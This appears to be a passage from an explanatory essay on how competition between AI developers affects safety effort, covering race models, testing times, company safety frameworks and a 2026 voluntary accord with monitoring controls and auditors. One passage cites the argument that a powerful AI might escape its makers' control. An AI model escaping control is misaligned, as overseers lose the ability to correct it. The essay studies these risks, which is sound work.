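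If American developers stopped completely, a Chinese follower four months behind would catch up in four months if it kept its pace. It would then slow down if it had mostly been copying, because it would have to find its own methods, but it would pull ahead if it had been making its own discoveries. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and the lag of open models has been fairly stable. Copying would produce a stable lag, but so would independent research at the same speed after a later start.

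## How racing affects the effort spent on safety

A developer that can't get its rivals to slow down still has to decide how careful to be. Safety effort is the time, staff and compute it uses to reduce risk, and the delay it accepts to do so. Cutting any of these can let it develop AI faster. Most formal work on this choice builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

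### A race between two teams

In the model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

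Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know these figures, and e is 0.5. In equilibrium, A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and B chooses 0.3. Both score 0.2, and A wins the tie under the model's rules. B could overtake A by cutting its safety slightly further, but its AI would then have less than a 30% chance of working. B's expected payoff if A wins is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B would do worse by overtaking.

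A would like to be safer, but B is too close behind. If A raised its safety to 0.7, its score would fall to 0.1, and B could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. B would prefer that to letting A win, which would be worth 0.35 to B. A therefore stays at 0.6 and accepts a 40% risk of disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals the capability gap between them divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e were 1 in this example, A's safety would fall to 0.3 and the risk would rise to 70%. If e stayed at 0.5 but the gap shrank to 0.1, the risk would be 80%. With e at 0.5, a gap of 0.5 or more would let A be completely safe.

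### More teams and more information

The choice is different if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the cost balance when:

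s = μ / (en)

Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. The table shows the average risk of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

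The percentages show the model's most surprising result, that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks, because it can't win by being careful. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut its safety to stay ahead. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of μ or e.

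Even within this model, there are exceptions where more information or more teams lower the risk. If e is 0.2 and μ is only 0.5, the risk is 72% when two teams know only their own capabilities, but 35% when they also know each other's. Adding teams can also help when each knows only its own capability. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

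### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, the chance that team 1 beats team 2 is:

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

(The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the teams have equal chances of winning, and as m grows the result approaches that of the original model. In one example, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only if m is above 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. If m is below 6, openness is safer than secrecy, because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less hard,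 and close rivals gain little from neglecting safety.

The American missile programme shows how secrecy can make a race riskier. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have taken such a risky course if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, because a country that knows it is far behind has less reason to race. The case is only an illustration, however, since Soviet leaders were hiding weakness and an AI company may be hiding strength.

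The original model also has each team choose its safety level only once. Real developers can watch their rivals and respond, which changes the value of information again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can hold back without any agreement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

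In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide new capabilities for some months can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to cheat. The harm from knowing rivals' capabilities is therefore the least robust of the 2013 results, since it occurs only if small leads decide the race and rivals can't respond to each other.

### Does safety always slow a developer down?

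Some safety work makes a product better. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers makes those answers more useful and less likely to be harmful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that designing a system to be safer can make it slower or worse at reasoning, but can sometimes improve its performance.

Customers can also reward safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes three ordinary incentives for a company to make safe products: customers who avoid dangerous ones, courts that award damages, and regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, expected these incentives to be weaker in AI than in other industries, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and may not care about harm to other people.

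Competition can increase safety effort. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that sells access to a language model and several firms that build products with it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each agency wants fewer expensive mistakes than its competitors, so together they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model's supplier may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit.

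Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes. An agency that gives bad advice loses customers to its competitors, but a catastrophe would hurt all companies, so preventing one gives no company an advantage. The assumption that safety slows a company down is therefore wrong for much everyday safety work. It is more accurate for long tests and delayed releases, which mainly protect people other than the customer.

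### Who pays for a disaster?

In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in reality a company that comes second may also train and use dangerous models. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by giving the loser's safety some weight in the overall risk. Suppose that teams don't know their capabilities and were not already completely safe. If both teams' safety matters equally and enmity is 0.9, each team chooses a safety level 55% as high as when only the winner's safety counts. This is because a team still gets the whole competitive advantage from neglecting safety, but its own precautions now determine only half of the risk.

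Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same reasoning to delay. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but the company may lose its lead. Gan measures the benefit of delay as a reduction in cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces H by at least:

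Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is how much they discount profits that arrive a month later, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the threshold is about 0.083. If the three companies decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, about one thirty-third of that threshold.

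Most of the difference comes from the contest for first place. This result is partly built into the model, because Gan chose κ so that competing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. The calculation shows how strong the incentive must be to explain such a race, but not whether AI companies face an incentive that strong.

A single careful company can only partly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, racing leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of the three companies nearly stops its capability research, the others slow down somewhat and the chance falls to 57%. If all three follow the same rule, it falls to 6%. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan also tests a starting figure of 25%. A common rule still helps in that case, but racing accounts for less of the risk.

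### What does the loser get?

In the 2013 model, a loser gets nothing only if enmity is 1. In a real market, companies that come second can do quite well. Askell and colleagues point out that these companies can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and learn what regulators will allow. They also note that AI development may have no finish line. A company that loses this year's contest can compete again next year, so it has less reason to take a desperate risk now. But the pressure to stay ahead would also continue indefinitely.

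*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms release AI too early when being first is valuable, but may wait if they can learn from a rival's experiment without taking the risk themselves.

Rivals can also share the gains on purpose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies deals in which the lagging country agrees not to develop a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the bargain under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. When being first is very valuable, such a deal works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

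In the 2013 model, the most dangerous race is a close one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that this depends on the trailing country's chance of winning and its hostility toward its rival. A country that has little chance of winning, or only moderately dislikes its rival, doesn't use a risky technology, so the risk is lower while the gap remains. A capable and very hostile country will gamble to overcome its disadvantage, and the risk falls if it catches up.

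*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some experimental support. People playing a simplified AI race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment shows that competition can make individuals less careful, but companies may behave differently because boards, lawyers and customers restrain them and they have far more money at stake.

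The finding that more competitors make a race less safe is more robust. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. With enough firms, they race even though each would expect to be worse off if it reached AGI. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. These models don't prove that a merger would be safe, because they leave out other dangers of having a single powerful company.

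Greater hostility also raises the risk or leaves it unchanged in the 2013 model and in both later models that include hostility. This is probably the most reliable of the original results.

### When cheaper safety makes things worse

If safety research makes a dangerous system less risky, a developer can take the benefit as lower risk or use it to go faster. Suppose a developer must choose between a careful version of its AI, with a 30% chance of winning the race and a 2% risk of disaster, and a fast version with a 60% chance of winning. Its rival's AI is harmless. If d is the risk of disaster and p is the chance of winning, each version is worth:

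(1 − d) × [p + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

At an enmity of 0.5, the careful version is worth 0.637. The fast version is worth 0.8 × (1 − d), so the developer chooses it once its risk, d, falls below about 20%. The table shows what happens as safety research makes the fast version safer.

| Risk of the fast version | Choice and actual risk, enmity 0.5 | Choice and actual risk, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Careful, 2% | Fast, 25% |
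| 15% | Fast, 15% | Fast, 15% |
| 1% | Fast, 1% | Fast, 1% |

At an enmity of 0.5, cutting the risk of the fast version from 25% to 15% leads the developer to switch to it, which raises the actual risk from 2% to 15%. Only a much larger cut makes the world safer than it was at the start. At an enmity of 1, the developer was going to use the fast version anyway, so every cut in its risk lowers the actual risk.

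Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find the same pattern in their larger model. Safety improvements can backfire when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technology, because the improvements make that technology tempting to use. The argument is weaker for improvements that apply only to systems already in use, or that come with a rule against releasing the fast version.

When safety research becomes more productive, developers might usually lose only part of the safety gain by moving faster. In Gan's model, a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept their old pace. They speed up instead, so the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

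Similarly, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that lowering the price of a developer's inputs, such as chips, can raise or lower safety, depending on whether extra compute does more for safety or for performance. Subsidising chips for every developer would therefore not necessarily improve safety.

### Races between states

Governments may accept risks that a company would not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race between the United States and China might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

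The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some physicists remained worried until the first test. The project also shows that work that starts as a race can continue at the same pace after the rival has gone. Fear of a German bomb is part of the reason the project moved so fast, but it can't be the whole reason for going ahead with the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

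In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a national race to build AGI also undermines the research meant to make it safe. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before more dangerous ones arrive. Much safety research tests for dangerous abilities, and the results are useful only if someone is willing to stop development when a test finds them. AI could also speed up safety research, but a government in a close race would be tempted to use that AI to improve capabilities instead.

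Some writers think threats could restrain such a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems close to giving the rival dominance. The state might start with cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh note that Plan A relies on a similar threat.

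If the threat of sabotage is credible, a state gains less by cutting corners, because its rival won't let it keep the advantage. But the rival has to notice the project in time, and satellites can spot a new data centre more easily than a better algorithm running in an old one. A state that fears sabotage could also hide its project, spread it over many sites or hurry to finish before an attack, all of which would make careful testing harder. Chan and colleagues treat pre-emptive action as one of the dangers of an intelligence explosion rather than a safeguard. Sabotage might deter an open attempt at dominance, but it seems a poor way to get either side to put more effort into safety.

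*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a national race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to attack before the project succeeds. An AI powerful enough to defeat another great power might also escape its makers' control, or give whoever commands it enough power to end democracy at home.

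This is a strong argument that both countries would be better off if neither raced. It is a weaker argument for one country stopping alone, because stopping would not make that country safe if its rival continued regardless. The argument therefore better supports an agreement that each side can verify. It is also weaker if advanced AI gives only an ordinary military advantage, though there would then be less reason to race.

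### What companies have put in writing

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the safeguards they intend to have in place before training or releasing dangerous models. Several explicitly account for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

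A footnote in Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision. The company might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without such safeguards, but would then also press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was less specific. It said the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

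Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and weakened its earlier promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

These texts are good evidence that companies see competition as a reason to change their standards, but weaker evidence that competition has lowered safety effort. A company can reserve the right to change its standards and never use it, or blame rivals for a change it wanted anyway. A weaker rule that a company keeps may also do more good than a stricter one that no company could follow alone.

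### Time, staff and compute

Testing time is a more direct measure of safety effort. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

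Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so less time doesn't have to mean less effort. But some problems take people a long time to find, and automated tests only cover what someone has thought to include. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-4 was a much bigger step for OpenAI than most of its later releases. Competition is a plausible reason for frequent releases, which leave less time to test each model, so the shorter testing time is probably the best single piece of evidence that racing has reduced one kind of safety effort at one company.

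Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including some at the leading AI companies. Many predicted that companies would keep future models that are good at AI research for themselves. The most common reason, mentioned in 12 interviews, was to protect a competitive advantage. Others predicted that competition and the need for revenue would push companies to release these models. Rivalry could therefore reduce outside scrutiny if companies keep models hidden, or shorten testing if they rush to release them.

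Figures on staff and compute would help more, but Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its compute. In Gan's model, companies devote 5% of their compute to safety, but that figure is an assumption.

Even accurate figures on safety effort would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company's compute grows 3.7-fold in a year, as OpenAI's spending on compute did after the release of ChatGPT, while the share used for safety falls by half. Its safety researchers would still have 1.85 times as much compute as before. Whether that counts as less effort depends on whether safety research has to keep up with the size of the models or only with the number of known problems. Racing might also not be the cause of the falling share, because a company without rivals might make the same choice if capability research became more profitable.

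The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

### The White House Accord

The broadest set of shared commitments so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Gan describes its four layers: controls that monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum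 standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before the standards are set.

Shared commitments can help with the problem the race models describe. If every company has to pay for a safety team and an auditor, none falls behind by doing so. Askell and colleagues list trust between developers among the things that make cooperation easier, and outside audits could provide some of that trust. However, the Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a company that suspects its rivals of doing the minimum would have no easy way to find out.

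The Accord also sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if it led every company to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. In this estimate, the companies respond by also putting more compute into capability research, which leaves less for their customers. With the same share for safety and a common limit on research speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%. The numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but the comparison suggests that safety teams and auditors can make a race less dangerous while companies still have the same reasons to race.
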